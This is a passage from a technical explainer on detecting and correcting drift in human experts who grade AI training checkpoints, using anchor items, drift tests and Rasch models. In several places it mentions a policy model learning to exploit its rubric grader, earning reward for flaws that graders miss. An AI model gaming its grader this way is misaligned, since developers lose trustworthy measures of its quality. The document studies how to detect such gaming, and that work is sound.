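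Agreement between the two routes proves less, because if the experts shrink every difference by the same factor in every session, the estimates still match and the model fits perfectly. To measure the effect of the mixture, developers could have two groups of experts grade the same outputs, one in a queue of mostly old outputs and the other in a queue of mostly new ones, and swap the groups halfway so that a harsher group doesn't distort the result. If the checkpoints are 10 points apart, and one queue is 80% old and the other 80% new, a weight of 0.3 would shift the grades by about 1.8 points. The test needs several hundred extra grades to fill the queues, so a team would probably run it once, before the campaign starts.

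## Re-grading anchor items to measure drift

Developers can measure drift with previously ungraded outputs from an old checkpoint only by comparing their average grade with that of another group. Part of any difference between the averages depends on which outputs happened to be in each group. Anchor items, which experts graded in an earlier session and grade again later without knowing it, avoid most of this chance variation. The output is the same both times, so a change in its grade must come from the experts.

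Educational testers call this trend scoring. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, reuses some questions from year to year and monitors how well its scorers agree on those questions within and across years.

### The procedure

1. In the first session, the coordinator stores every expert grade with the output's code, the expert's name and the date.
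2. The coordinator draws the anchor items at random from these outputs.
3. In each later session, the coordinator puts the anchor items in the shuffled queue under new codes, with nothing to mark them as repeats.
4. The experts grade them under the same rubric as everything else.
5. The developers subtract each item's first grade from its new one. The mean of these differences estimates *d* for that session.
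6. The developers leave the re-grades out of the checkpoint averages, so that no output counts twice.

In the hypothetical campaign where harsher experts made the grader appear to decay, the anchor items from the first checkpoint averaged 60 at first and 55 on re-grading, so *d* is −5. In the campaign where lenient experts hid the grader's decay, the same items averaged 66 on re-grading, so *d* is +6. Old-checkpoint samples gave the same two values of *d*, so the grader's estimated bias is unchanged.

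The queue still needs some old-checkpoint samples. If it contained only new outputs and anchor items, an expert who noticed an older checkpoint's style could guess that the output was a repeat.

If one expert graded an item in March and another re-grades it in May, the difference in grades includes any difference in severity between the two. That is acceptable for the routine check, because *d* measures how far the panel's average has moved, and the average can move because members change or because their standards do. As with old-checkpoint samples, each member should get the same proportion of anchor items. To find out whether a particular expert has drifted, the developers need that expert to re-grade items he or she graded before.

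Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a related practice for checking raters' accuracy, in which a testing programme mixes responses with known expert scores into the live queue and retrains or dismisses raters who mis-score too many of them. Re-grading anchor items measures change in the grades instead, so the first grades don't need to be right.

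### How precise the estimate is

Suppose that expert grades vary from output to output with a standard deviation of 20 points, twice the spread assumed earlier, because the prompts differ a lot in difficulty. An expert who re-grades an output does not reproduce the old grade exactly, and the differences between old and new grades have a standard deviation of 12. With 100 anchor items, the standard error of the estimated drift is

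12 / √100 = 1.2 points

With 100 fresh old-checkpoint samples in each of two sessions, it is

20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 2.8 points

Matching the anchor items' precision would take about 560 fresh outputs in each session. Re-grading is more precise because the two grades of one output are correlated, at 0.82 under these assumptions. If experts were so inconsistent that the correlation was zero, re-grading would be no more precise than grading fresh outputs.

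Comparing the gaps between the rubric grader's and the expert's scores, as in mixed sessions, would lower the 2.8 to 1.8, assuming the same correlation of 0.8 as before. Anchor items still do better, and they don't require the rubric grader's scores.

A standard error of 1.2 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 points either way. Congdon and McQueen found a difference between rating days of 24% of a standard deviation among essay markers, which would be 4.8 points on this scale. With 100 items, a drift that large would nearly always be detected, but a drift of 2.4 points would be detected only about half the time. Detecting a 2.4-point drift 80% of the time takes about 200 items.

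Drift on a single criterion is harder to measure. If experts reverse one in five verdicts when they re-grade outputs, the standard error of the change in that criterion's pass rate is 4.5 percentage points with 100 items. Measuring it matters because experts can become stricter on one criterion and looser on another, as Measurement Inc.'s essay raters did, while their total scores barely change.

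### The selection trap

Anchor items should be drawn at random, because any choice that depends on the first grade can make grades appear to drift when they haven't. This can happen when a team hand-picks clear examples of good and bad outputs, or equal numbers of each grade.

An output with a very high grade is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, such as a generous reading of a borderline criterion, that won't carry over to the next grading. Suppose the first checkpoint averages 60 and the developers pick anchor items whose first grades average 80. With the correlation of 0.82 from above, experts whose standard hasn't changed will give those items an average of 60 + 0.82 × 20 = 76.4. With a standard error of 1.2, the drop is three standard errors, so the developers will confidently but wrongly conclude that the experts have become 3.6 points harsher.

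Researchers at the Educational Testing Service have studied this problem in several reports. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives three small tables of 100 responses each, scored 1 or 2. In all three, a response has an even chance of getting a 1 or a 2 when re-scored, whatever its first score. The tables differ only in the mix of responses chosen for re-scoring.

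| First scores of the chosen responses | Re-scores of those that first got 1 | Re-scores of those that first got 2 | First mean | New mean | Apparent drift | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 25 ones, 25 twos | 25 ones, 25 twos | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 5 ones, 5 twos | 45 ones, 45 twos | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −6.83 |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 40 ones, 40 twos | 10 ones, 10 twos | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 | 4.66 |

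The *t* value comes from the usual paired test of whether two means differ, and anything beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The same scorers therefore appear steady, much harsher or much more lenient depending on which responses the programme picked. (The report's own headings put the first scores in the columns, which reverses the signs, but the chances are equal across the three tables only if the first scores are in the rows, as here.)

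Scorers who grade at random are an extreme case. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives a more realistic example, in which 80% of responses pass at first. On re-grading, scorers pass 90% of the responses that first passed and 40% of those that first failed. The last row of the table extends the example to a team that picks equal numbers of passes and fails to re-grade.

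| Passes among the chosen responses | Pass rate on re-scoring | Apparent drift, in points | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the whole first session | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | −5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | +5 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 65% | +15 | 0.50 |

Kappa doesn't avoid this problem, because it also depends on which responses are chosen for re-grading. In most of the cases that McClellan and colleagues calculated, the choice lowered kappa, making it look as though the scoring had got worse. The choice doesn't affect the odds ratio, but the odds ratio measures how closely the two sets of scores are associated, so a uniform shift in severity can leave it almost unchanged.

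A bad choice of items can also hide real drift. If the experts have become strict enough to lower the pass rate by 5 points, and the chosen items create 5 points of false leniency, the two cancel and the measured drift is zero.

The remedy is to measure how much grades change before graders have had time to drift. During the first session, the experts grade a sample of the outputs twice. For items that initially passed, the developers compare the grades from a later session with the second grades that passing items in the sample received during the first session. They do the same for items that initially failed, then average the two differences, weighted by the shares of passes and fails in the first session.

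The scorers above, for example, regraded outputs in the first session and passed 90% of those that had passed and 40% of those that had failed. The team chose 50 passes and 50 fails as anchor items. In a later session, the scorers passed 42 of the 50 passes and 14 of the 50 fails.

| First grade | Share of the first session | Passed again in the first session | Passed in the later session | Difference, in points |
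|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80% | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| Fail | 20% | 40% | 28% | −12 |

Comparing the grades separately for outputs that first passed and outputs that first failed shows that the experts have become harsher on both. The weighted drift is 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−12) = −7.2 points. A plain comparison makes them seem 6 points more lenient, because passes rose from 50 to 56. The method works only if the repeat grades in the first session and the later re-grades of the anchor items are produced in the same way. If a different expert gave the repeat grade in the first session, a different expert should re-grade the anchor items too.

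Donoghue and Sgammato tested the remedy in a simulation with 78,750 combinations of sample size, scoring scale, drift and method of choosing responses, each run 1,000 times. The plain paired test had an acceptable false-alarm rate only when the chosen responses had the same mix of scores as the whole first occasion. With equal numbers from each score, false alarms were far too common. The best version of the comparison by first score raised a false alarm about 2% of the time, however the responses were chosen, and detected real changes in 79% of runs on average. That detection rate is slightly optimistic here, because the smallest simulated shift in severity was half a standard deviation of response quality, about twice the difference that Congdon and McQueen found between days.

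Teams that chose their anchor items badly and have no repeat grades can reweight the items to match the first session's mix of grades. According to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022), this gives the right answer on average, but the usual significance tests may be invalid.

Choosing anchors at random takes no extra work and avoids this problem, since first grades that were too high or too low by chance balance out, but rare grades hardly appear. NAEP combines random choice with selection by score, partly so that it has enough responses with unusual scores to diagnose scoring errors. In checkpoint grading, the coordinator can instead group outputs by prompt, length or the rubric grader's score and sample from each group, because none of these depends on how generous the expert was when first grading.

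### Memory, spacing and numbers

Re-grading measures drift only if the expert judges the output afresh. An expert who recognises an output may repeat the old grade, out of habit or to appear consistent. Suppose the experts' true drift is −5 points and they remember 30% of the anchor items well enough to repeat their first grade. The measured drift is then −3.5 points. Memory also makes the old and new grades agree more closely, which shrinks the standard error and makes the biased estimate look more precise.

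The hip X-ray study by Maheu and colleagues left at least 15 days between readings and changed every code. Radiographs look much alike, but an expert may remember a model's bizarre mistake for months. Longer gaps help, but they delay the first warning of drift. A bank of anchor items avoids much of this problem. If the experts grade 400 outputs in the first session, the coordinator can send back a different 100 in each of the next four sessions, so nobody sees any output more than twice.

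Another way to measure drift is to swap items between experts. Experts A and B each grade half of the items in the first session, and later each grades the other's half. If B is 4 points harsher than A, the items A graded first lose 4 points and the items B graded first gain 4, so the difference cancels in the average and leaves the mean drift of the two experts. Memory can't affect the second grades because neither expert has seen those outputs before. But two experts disagree with each other more than one expert's repeated grades differ, so the estimate is less precise for the same number of items. It also doesn't identify which expert drifted.

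*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends 100 items by default, including borderline cases because they are sensitive to drift. The paper is written for researchers who use a language model as the annotator, but its figure agrees with the calculation above. Including borderline cases requires more care with human experts. A change in the pass mark affects only outputs near it, so a set full of borderline outputs will exaggerate the effect on the checkpoint's pass rate. Developers who want extra borderline items should choose them by something other than the first expert grade, and weight each group in the average by its share of the checkpoint's outputs.

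### Faults that early items cannot show

Anchor items from the first checkpoint cannot reveal a change in experts' tolerance for a habit that the policy learned later, because the early outputs don't contain that habit. Adding more items from that checkpoint doesn't help.

Suppose the anchor items come from the first checkpoint, whose outputs either explain a risk properly or don't mention it, and the policy later learns to mention it in passing. The experts accept a passing mention at first, but by the sixth session they reject it, and a quarter of new outputs lose 20 points. The average gap between the rubric grader's scores and the experts' grades widens by 5 points, but the anchor items get exactly their old grades because none of them mentions the risk in passing. A developer who relies on the anchor items will wrongly attribute the wider gap to the rubric grader.

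McClellan and colleagues describe the same weakness in school tests. If few pupils got the top score on a question the first time, a representative sample for re-scoring contains few top-scoring answers. If pupils do better the next time, the programme can hardly check whether its scorers still award the top score by the same standard.

Each checkpoint should contribute new anchor items. An output first graded in session 3 already reflects the drift up to that point, so re-grading it in session 5 measures *d*₅ − *d*₃. To estimate *d*₅, the developers have to add the estimate of *d*₃ from the original items. With 100 items at each stage and a standard error of 1.2 for each estimate, the sum has a standard error of 1.7.

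New items also can't show how the experts would have graded a habit before it existed. In the example, items added at the third checkpoint would reveal that the experts stopped accepting a passing mention only if they stopped after session 3. A team that has an earlier training run on the same task can partly avoid this problem by including some of that run's late outputs in the first session, so that the experts grade the likely tricks before the new policy learns them. This doesn't cover tricks that nobody foresaw.

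### Eighty hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the labelling exercise in which one annotator's rate jumped between two batches, is a recent example of hidden re-grading. Two annotators labelled uses of the phrase "rather than" as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. In each batch, 40 items from early in an annotator's order reappeared later under new identifiers, making 80 repeats per person. The published rates exclude these repeats.

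One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80 items, and the other did so on 67. These figures mainly reflect inconsistency, whereas drift would appear as label changes that lean in one direction. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away. Neither imbalance is statistically significant.

This is weak evidence of stability, since so few labels were "annoying". Among 80 repeats, a jump as large as the one between the batches would amount to only three or four labels. Items were also repeated only within the same batch, so the comparison covers only drift within a batch. Repeating items from the first batch in the second would have tested whether the annotator or the passages had changed.

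The other annotator's rate on 2026 papers was steady across both batches, at about 11.5%, but rose to 17.9% in a separate set that the two labelled later. The researchers think this fits a growing sensitivity to the phrase, which the annotator had also reported. The later set contained different passages, so again, repeating a few earlier ones could have shown whether the annotator's standard had changed. In a checkpoint campaign, graders therefore have to grade the same anchor items before and after the checkpoints change.

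### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Companies that run language-model products such as chatbots have a version of the same problem. A strong language model, the judge, scores the product's answers, and an engineer gets an alert when the scores fall. But the provider may have updated the judge, so a fall may mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchor items that people scored before monitoring began. The current judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals. Because these items never change, any movement in their scores points to the judge rather than the product.

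It is hard to tell whether a shift in anchor scores is more than noise. A common approach is a *z*-test of whether the recent average differs from the original by more than chance would explain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Monitoring teams repeat the test whenever a new score arrives, and each repetition adds to the overall risk of a false alarm. When Li ran this procedure on streams in which nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of them with one dataset and 67% with another.

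His alternative works like a series of bets.

1. For each re-scored anchor item, take the judge's score minus the human score, both between 0 and 1, then add 1 and divide by 2. The result, *g*, also lies between 0 and 1.
2. Before monitoring starts, calculate the average of *g* over all anchor items with the original judge. Call it *q*.
3. Start with a stake of 1 unit. After each re-scored item, multiply the holdings by 1 + λ(*q* − *g*), where λ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier results.
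4. Raise an alarm if the holdings ever reach a fixed threshold.

If the judge hasn't changed, *g* equals *q* on average and the bet is fair, so the holdings have no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 in a fair game is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts, so Li can check the holdings repeatedly without raising that limit. Li places two bets on each rubric, one to detect a stricter judge and one to detect a more lenient one. Five rubrics require ten bets, so a threshold of 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

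Suppose *q* is 0.50 and the judge becomes stricter by 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale, so that *g* falls to 0.45. With λ at 1, each re-scored item multiplies the holdings by 1.05, and they pass 100 after 95 items. If every fifth score goes to an anchor item, reaching that point takes 475 scores. Actual scores fluctuate, which slows the growth, but Li's method adjusts the size of the bet as evidence comes in.

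A separate test of the same type monitors the product for falling scores. An alarm from this test alone is attributed to a change in the system, and an alarm from the anchor items alone to a change in the judge. If both alarms occur, the change is attributed to the judge, unless the anchor alarm came more than a set number of scores after the product alarm. This grace period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and may set off the product alarm before the anchor items have accumulated enough evidence.

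Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, with 60 simulated streams per condition, 200 anchor items, and a change a quarter of the way through each stream. When the judge was replaced with a newer, slightly more lenient model, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, and it never attributed the change to the product. Li acknowledges that this was partly guaranteed, because the product's monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge raises them.

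A stricter scoring prompt was a better test. With a grace period of 300 scores, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. (The paper reports 240 out of 240 for summaries, but its results table has 120 runs.) With a grace period of 50, it wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 29 of the 120 runs on assistant answers. Anchor items must also be plentiful. In a test with a large artificial shift, re-scoring 50 items once every 20 scores led to the wrong verdict in 48 of 60 streams, because the product's alarm kept going off long before the anchor items' alarm.

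The rule outputs only a label, so if the judge and the product change together, the result is "changed judge" and the decline in the product has to be identified later. Li also pools the anchor items across topics, which makes it harder to notice when a judge has changed on only one topic.

### When the drifting rater is a person

Li tested only language-model judges, but the same reasoning applies to expert grading. In a checkpoint campaign, the same anchor items can be used to check both the experts and the rubric grader. Re-running the grader on them each session costs almost nothing. The table shows what to expect under each possible cause when the measured gap on new outputs widens.

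| Cause | Expert grades on anchor items | Rubric grader's scores on anchor items |
|---|---|---|
| The experts have become harsher | Fall | Stay the same |
| The provider has replaced the grader with a more generous version | Stay the same | Rise |
| The policy has learned to exploit the grader | Stay the same | Stay the same |

The last row holds only if the anchor items include the kinds of output that the experts now treat differently.

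A language-model judge can re-score the same 200 items indefinitely because it keeps no memory of them between calls. An expert would remember them, so the developers need a larger stock of items and can collect far fewer re-grades. In the tests above, one score in five went to an anchor item. At that rate, a session of 100 new outputs would include 25 re-grades, which alone would leave a standard error of 2.4 points.

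The baseline is also less certain. Li can calculate the original judge's average exactly from its stored scores, but the experts' first grades contain random error, about 8.5 points per grade under the assumptions used here, or 0.85 points for the mean of 100 items. Every later session is compared with those same first grades, so the error recurs in each comparison, and a test that accumulates evidence will eventually register it as drift. Having the experts grade the anchor items three times during the first session, with some days between, would reduce the error in the mean to about 0.5 points.

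Most campaigns have too few sessions to need the betting scheme. If a team tests for drift at the 5% level in each of 11 later sessions, the risk of at least one false alarm is 43% if the tests are independent, and somewhat lower if they share the same first grades. Dividing the 5% level by 11 for each test keeps the total risk under 5%. With a standard error of 1.2, the team would then act on a measured drift of 3.4 points or more, instead of 2.4. Li's approach is more useful when experts grade continuously and nobody knows when the campaign will end.

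An alarm also works less well for human experts than for model judges. A provider's update changes a model judge abruptly, so it makes sense to suspend the monitor until someone has checked the new version. Experts shift a little from one session to the next, sometimes back towards where they began, so a betting test can lose in one week the evidence it gained in another. Developers therefore need the estimate of *d* and its standard error for every session, even when no test has raised an alarm.

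## Correcting the scores, and deciding whose standard to keep

Once developers have an estimate of *d* for a session, they can correct the routine check by adding it to the measured gap. The gap equals *b* − *d*, so

*b* = measured gap + *d*

In the two running examples, this gives 7 − 5 = 2 points where harsher expert scoring looked like grader decay, and 2 + 6 = 8 points where lenient expert scoring hid it.

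### What the correction does to the uncertainty

The estimate of *d* has an error of its own, which the correction adds to the result. Suppose the gap has grown by 3 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the anchor items put *d* at −1 with a standard error of 1.2. If the two errors are independent, the corrected growth has a standard error of

√(1.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.9

Before the correction, the growth was two standard errors above zero, which many teams would accept as evidence that the grader had decayed. After the correction, the growth is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 5.8, so the grader may not have decayed. Even if the anchor items had shown no drift, the interval would still include zero, running from −0.8 to 6.8.

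On average, the correction improves the estimate only if the true drift is larger than the standard error of the estimated drift, here 1.2 points. For smaller drifts, the correction adds more noise than the bias it removes. Correcting only the sessions where the drift is statistically significant would leave drifts of up to about 2.4 points in the record. It is safer to decide before the campaign to correct every session, whichever way this moves the result.

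*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* shows how much a correction can change a conclusion. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each also rated one human-written idea in both waves without being told that it would return. Between the waves, the team tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to the first ratings. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but ratings of the repeated human-written idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each participant's own drift, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points.

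The study concludes that the improvement disappeared after correction, but its data don't establish this. The corrected change has a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so it is compatible with either the original gain or no change. The drift estimate is also uncertain (interval −0.12 to 1.01) because each participant re-rated only one idea. The correction is a good reason to doubt the improvement, but ruling the improvement out would have required more repeated ideas.

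### Models for many experts and sessions

A single value of *d* treats the experts as one rater. When they differ in severity and grade different outputs, developers can estimate all the effects together with the many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers have used for decades. It describes the odds of an output getting one score instead of the next one down:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

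*P*ₖ is the probability of score *k*, θ is the output's quality, δ is the criterion's difficulty, α is the expert's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to move up to score *k*. On a pass/fail criterion, raising an expert's severity by 0.5 cuts a borderline output's chance of passing from 50% to 38%, but cuts a very good output's chance only from 95% to 92%. A correction of a fixed number of points would adjust both outputs by the same amount.

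Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings from an OpenAI project that used human feedback to train models to write summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles, written by 19 sources that included human writers and models trained in different ways. On the raw averages, the best model trained on human feedback ranked third among the models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of the human-written summaries.

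The change in ranking is large enough to matter to a developer, but it doesn't prove that the new ranking is correct. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source's summaries separately, and couldn't estimate a version with a term for the source. Separate fits don't necessarily share a zero point, so comparing sources is risky. Each rater's severity also varied between sources, although some of these estimates came from small samples.

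For a long campaign, developers could estimate each expert's severity separately in every session, but each estimate would depend on few grades. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, steadies the estimates by assuming that a rater's severity usually stays close to its previous value:

α₁ ~ N(0, 1)

αₜ ~ N(αₜ₋₁, σ)

N(*m*, *s*) is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and αₜ is the rater's severity in session *t*. Each rater has their own σ, which is near zero for a steady rater and larger for one who drifts. The quality of the work being rated has a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale.

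Uto tested the model on 134 student essays, which ten raters each marked over four days in their own random order. Five more raters were told to distort their scores, three of them by changing their severity from day to day. The estimated severity of a rater told to become harsher rose from −1.19 on the first day to 0.32 on the last, so by the last day an essay had to be about 1.5 standard deviations better to earn the same score. The three raters told to change their severity had σ values from 0.33 to 0.72, compared with 0.10 to 0.37 for the ten ordinary raters. One ordinary rater drifted more than a rater told to become gradually more lenient.

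In simulations, the typical error in the severity estimates was 0.165 with the link between sessions and 0.244 without it. The link helped more when only two or three raters marked each essay. The test favoured the model because Uto generated the data from the model's own assumptions. The result also depends on how much drift the analyst expects. Expecting almost none flattened real changes, while allowing for a great deal made steady raters look erratic.

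Uto's essay data could reveal even a drift that all the raters shared, because each essay came early for some raters and late for others. A campaign that grades one checkpoint per session has no such overlap, so the analyst's assumptions would determine how much of a rise in scores is attributed to better outputs and how much to more lenient experts. Uto's model also treats all the essays as one population, so a team would have to modify it to give each checkpoint its own average quality.

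### Links that drift

When two sessions have few outputs in common, the experts who took part in both are the main link between them. Examination boards have a similar problem when they compare two exams taken by different candidates. They link the exams through shared raters and tasks, keeping the rater severity and task difficulty estimated from the first exam. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) simulates what happens when that severity or difficulty has changed by the second exam.

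With 100 candidates, ten tasks, ten raters and a somewhat weaker second group of candidates, one shared rater and two shared tasks were enough for an accurate link. When about half of the shared raters and tasks drifted, the link needed three raters and two tasks, or one rater and four tasks. Sparse grading raised the number needed much more. With 1,000 candidates and only two of 20 raters marking each performance, the link needed about twelve shared raters and tasks in total, even without drift.

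The drift in these simulations was small and random, so shared raters who became more lenient partly offset those who became harsher. Adding raters would not help if they all drifted the same way. If every shared rater became 0.3 units harsher, every output in the new session would appear 0.3 units worse.

### Experts with few grades

An expert who has graded only a handful of outputs may look harsh by chance, and a full correction for that apparent harshness would add error to the scores. Statisticians handle this by shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to people who rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each person, the method fits a line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. It then pulls the slope and the offset of the line towards the group's,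 keeping this share of the individual estimate:

weight = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of the person's estimate)

Suppose experts' severities have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one expert's grades on shared outputs average 8 points below the group's. If a single comparison has a standard deviation of 12 points, then with six shared outputs the 8-point gap gets a weight of 0.51, and the correction is 4.1 points. With 48, the weight is 0.89 and the correction is 7.1 points.

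Raj tested the method on 1,394 people. The typical error in predicting their ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the gain came from the offsets. Shrinkage mainly helps with people who have few ratings. It beat the common line with as few as five ratings per person, while separate lines needed about 20. But shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of people, which is often a risk for those whose ratings are unusual for good reason.

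Each person's line stays the same over time. When Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, they still reduced the error by 7.55%, compared with 8.58% in the main test. But a person who drifted steadily for months would need a new line.

The method calibrates people against the reward model, so developers need to adapt it for a checkpoint campaign. They should calibrate experts against one another on shared outputs. If they calibrated experts against the rubric grader instead, the experts' offsets would absorb the grader's bias, and the gap between expert and grader scores would shrink whether or not the grader was sound. Calibrating experts against one another corrects for an unusually harsh expert but not for drift shared by the whole panel, which still requires anchor items.

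### Where one correction is not enough

Developers estimate drift on one set of outputs and use that estimate to correct grades on another. The corrected grades are wrong if drift differs between the two sets.

Suppose a criterion is worth 20 points, and the experts used to give full marks to answers that partly met it but now give them none. Ten per cent of the first checkpoint's outputs partly meet it, so re-grading them gives an average drift of −2 points. At the last checkpoint 40% of outputs partly meet it, so the same change in the experts lowers the average score by 8 points. Applying the 2-point correction to the last checkpoint would leave 6 points of false decay. Developers can do better by estimating the drift for each kind of answer. Here each partial answer loses 20 points, so a checkpoint with 40% partial answers needs a correction of 8 points. But a random set of 100 anchor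 items from the first checkpoint would have only about ten partial answers, so this estimate would be rough.

Severity can also differ by criterion. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human raters on a ten-question scale for hateful comments. Humans and models spaced the milder questions, such as whether a comment was disrespectful or insulting, in a similar way. The models required much more before they agreed that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The two groups' overall scores still ranked the comments almost identically (correlation 0.916), so a single correction for severity could look adequate but be wrong for the most serious questions.

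Hoskens and Wilson's version of the Rasch model gives each rater a separate severity for every item and period. With six experts, eight sessions and ten criteria, that means 480 severities, compared with 48 if each expert has one per session. Few campaigns have enough repeated grades to estimate all 480 well. A team could estimate separate severities for the few criteria that matter most and use one shared severity for the rest.

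Drift that depends on quality needs a different formula. If the experts' grades are only half as far from 60 as before, dividing the distance from 60 by 0.5 turns a grade of 65 back into 70, but it also doubles the standard error. Developers should estimate this factor by comparing the spread of the old and new grades. A line fitted through the pairs of grades would have a slope below 1 even if the experts hadn't drifted, because the first grades contain random error that doesn't repeat.

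The Duke study gives some reason to think that experts' drift is fairly uniform. Scores for higher-rated ideas did not drift differently from scores for lower-rated ones, and the importance participants gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change significantly. But the repeated ideas came from published papers and scored much higher than the AI-generated ones, so they would not have revealed whether participants had grown tired of the AI ideas in particular.

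### Whose standard to keep

The calculations so far treat the first session's standard as the zero point by convention, which doesn't mean the first grades are right. If the experts have become tired or careless, their early grades are better, and correcting the late ones moves the average in the right direction. But the correction doesn't recover the individual faults they missed, so developers who want to know which criteria the policy exploits need rested experts to grade the late outputs again.

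If an expert has learned to recognise a real fault, the late grades are better. Suppose a physician discovers in the fourth of six sessions that some answers cite medical guidelines that don't exist, and starts checking every reference. The first checkpoint's outputs averaged 60 originally and 57 when re-graded, because a few of them also contained invented references. The table shows the result with each standard as the zero point.

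| | First session's standard | Sixth session's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of checkpoint 1 (grader's mean 62) | 60 | 57 |
| Quality of checkpoint 6 (grader's mean 72) | 68 | 65 |
| Grader bias at checkpoint 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Grader bias at checkpoint 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Grader decay | 2 | 2 |

The decay is the same in both columns because the calculation always compares two checkpoints using their grades from session 6. Choosing the old standard therefore doesn't protect the estimate of decay from poor grading in that session. If tired experts overlook a trick that only the new outputs contain, the developers will underestimate the decay in both columns.

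The choice of standard affects the level of the scores. Under the old standard, the model receives 3 points for references that the physician now knows to be false. Under the new one, the grader was 5 points too generous from the beginning, which is a reason to rewrite the grader even if it had not decayed. The developers should keep the late grades and have the outputs from sessions 1 to 3 re-graded on references.

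*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), a study of 124,000 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR, offers a possible example of a reasonable change of standard. It applied an automatic rater with a fixed prompt to papers from different years and found that human reviewers had begun to give less weight to complex wording after it became easy to produce. Experts grading checkpoints could change in a similar way if neat headings impressed them at first but they stopped rewarding them once every output had them. The study argues that a stable automatic rater can help detect such a change but shouldn't be mistaken for the correct standard.

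### Letting other experts judge the disputed items

Re-grading shows that a standard has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. To find out, developers can give the disputed items to experts who haven't taken part in the campaign. No one seems to have tested this on checkpoint grades, but it could work as follows.

1. The coordinator collects the anchor items on which an expert's verdict on a criterion changed between sessions.
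2. Another expert, the adjudicator, reads each output with the rubric and reaches a verdict before seeing anyone else's.
3. The adjudicator then sees the two old verdicts with their reasons, in random order and without dates, and chooses the one that the rubric supports, pointing to the passage that decides it.
4. The coordinator counts how often the adjudicators chose the later verdict.

If an expert's verdicts differ only by chance, the adjudicators should choose the later one about half the time. With 40 disputed items, they would be unlikely to choose the later verdict 27 or more times by chance, so that result would suggest the expert has learned something. Thirteen or fewer would suggest fatigue or carelessness. A result in between could mean that the two verdicts are equally defensible, or that there are too few items to tell.

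The reasons could bias this test. An expert who fails an output can quote the fault, while one who passes it has little to quote, so the failing verdict may seem more convincing. Adjudicators would then choose a harsher late standard too often. The coordinator can check for this with items on which two experts disagreed in the same session. If adjudicators choose the failing verdict for 70% of those items, the coordinator should expect them to choose it for about 28 of 40 items that went from pass to fail, even if the expert's judgment had not improved. Comparing the final choices with the verdicts from step 2 also shows how much the reasons persuaded the adjudicators.

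Sometimes the rubric supports both verdicts. A criterion such as "mentions the main risks" doesn't specify whether naming a risk is enough, so more expertise won't settle the question. The rubric's owner has to choose an interpretation and write it down. The experts then re-grade that criterion wherever they used the other interpretation.

### Re-tuning the grader

Developers who see a large gap may adjust the rubric grader until it agrees with the experts again, for example by rewriting its instructions to include the latest expert grades as examples. This makes *b* equal to *d*, so the gap falls to zero even if the experts have drifted. The table shows the effect on the two running examples.

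| | Imitation | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 |
| Experts' mean | 65 | 66 |
| Grader's mean before re-tuning | 72 | 68 |
| Grader's mean after re-tuning | 65 | 66 |
| Measured gap after re-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Grader bias before re-tuning | 2 | 8 |
| Grader bias after re-tuning | −5 | 6 |

In the imitation campaign, re-tuning makes a sound grader worse. In the masking campaign, it removes 2 of the 8 points of bias and hides the other 6 from the routine check. Training then continues with a grader that has the experts' leniency built in, so the policy is rewarded for flaws the experts have stopped noticing.

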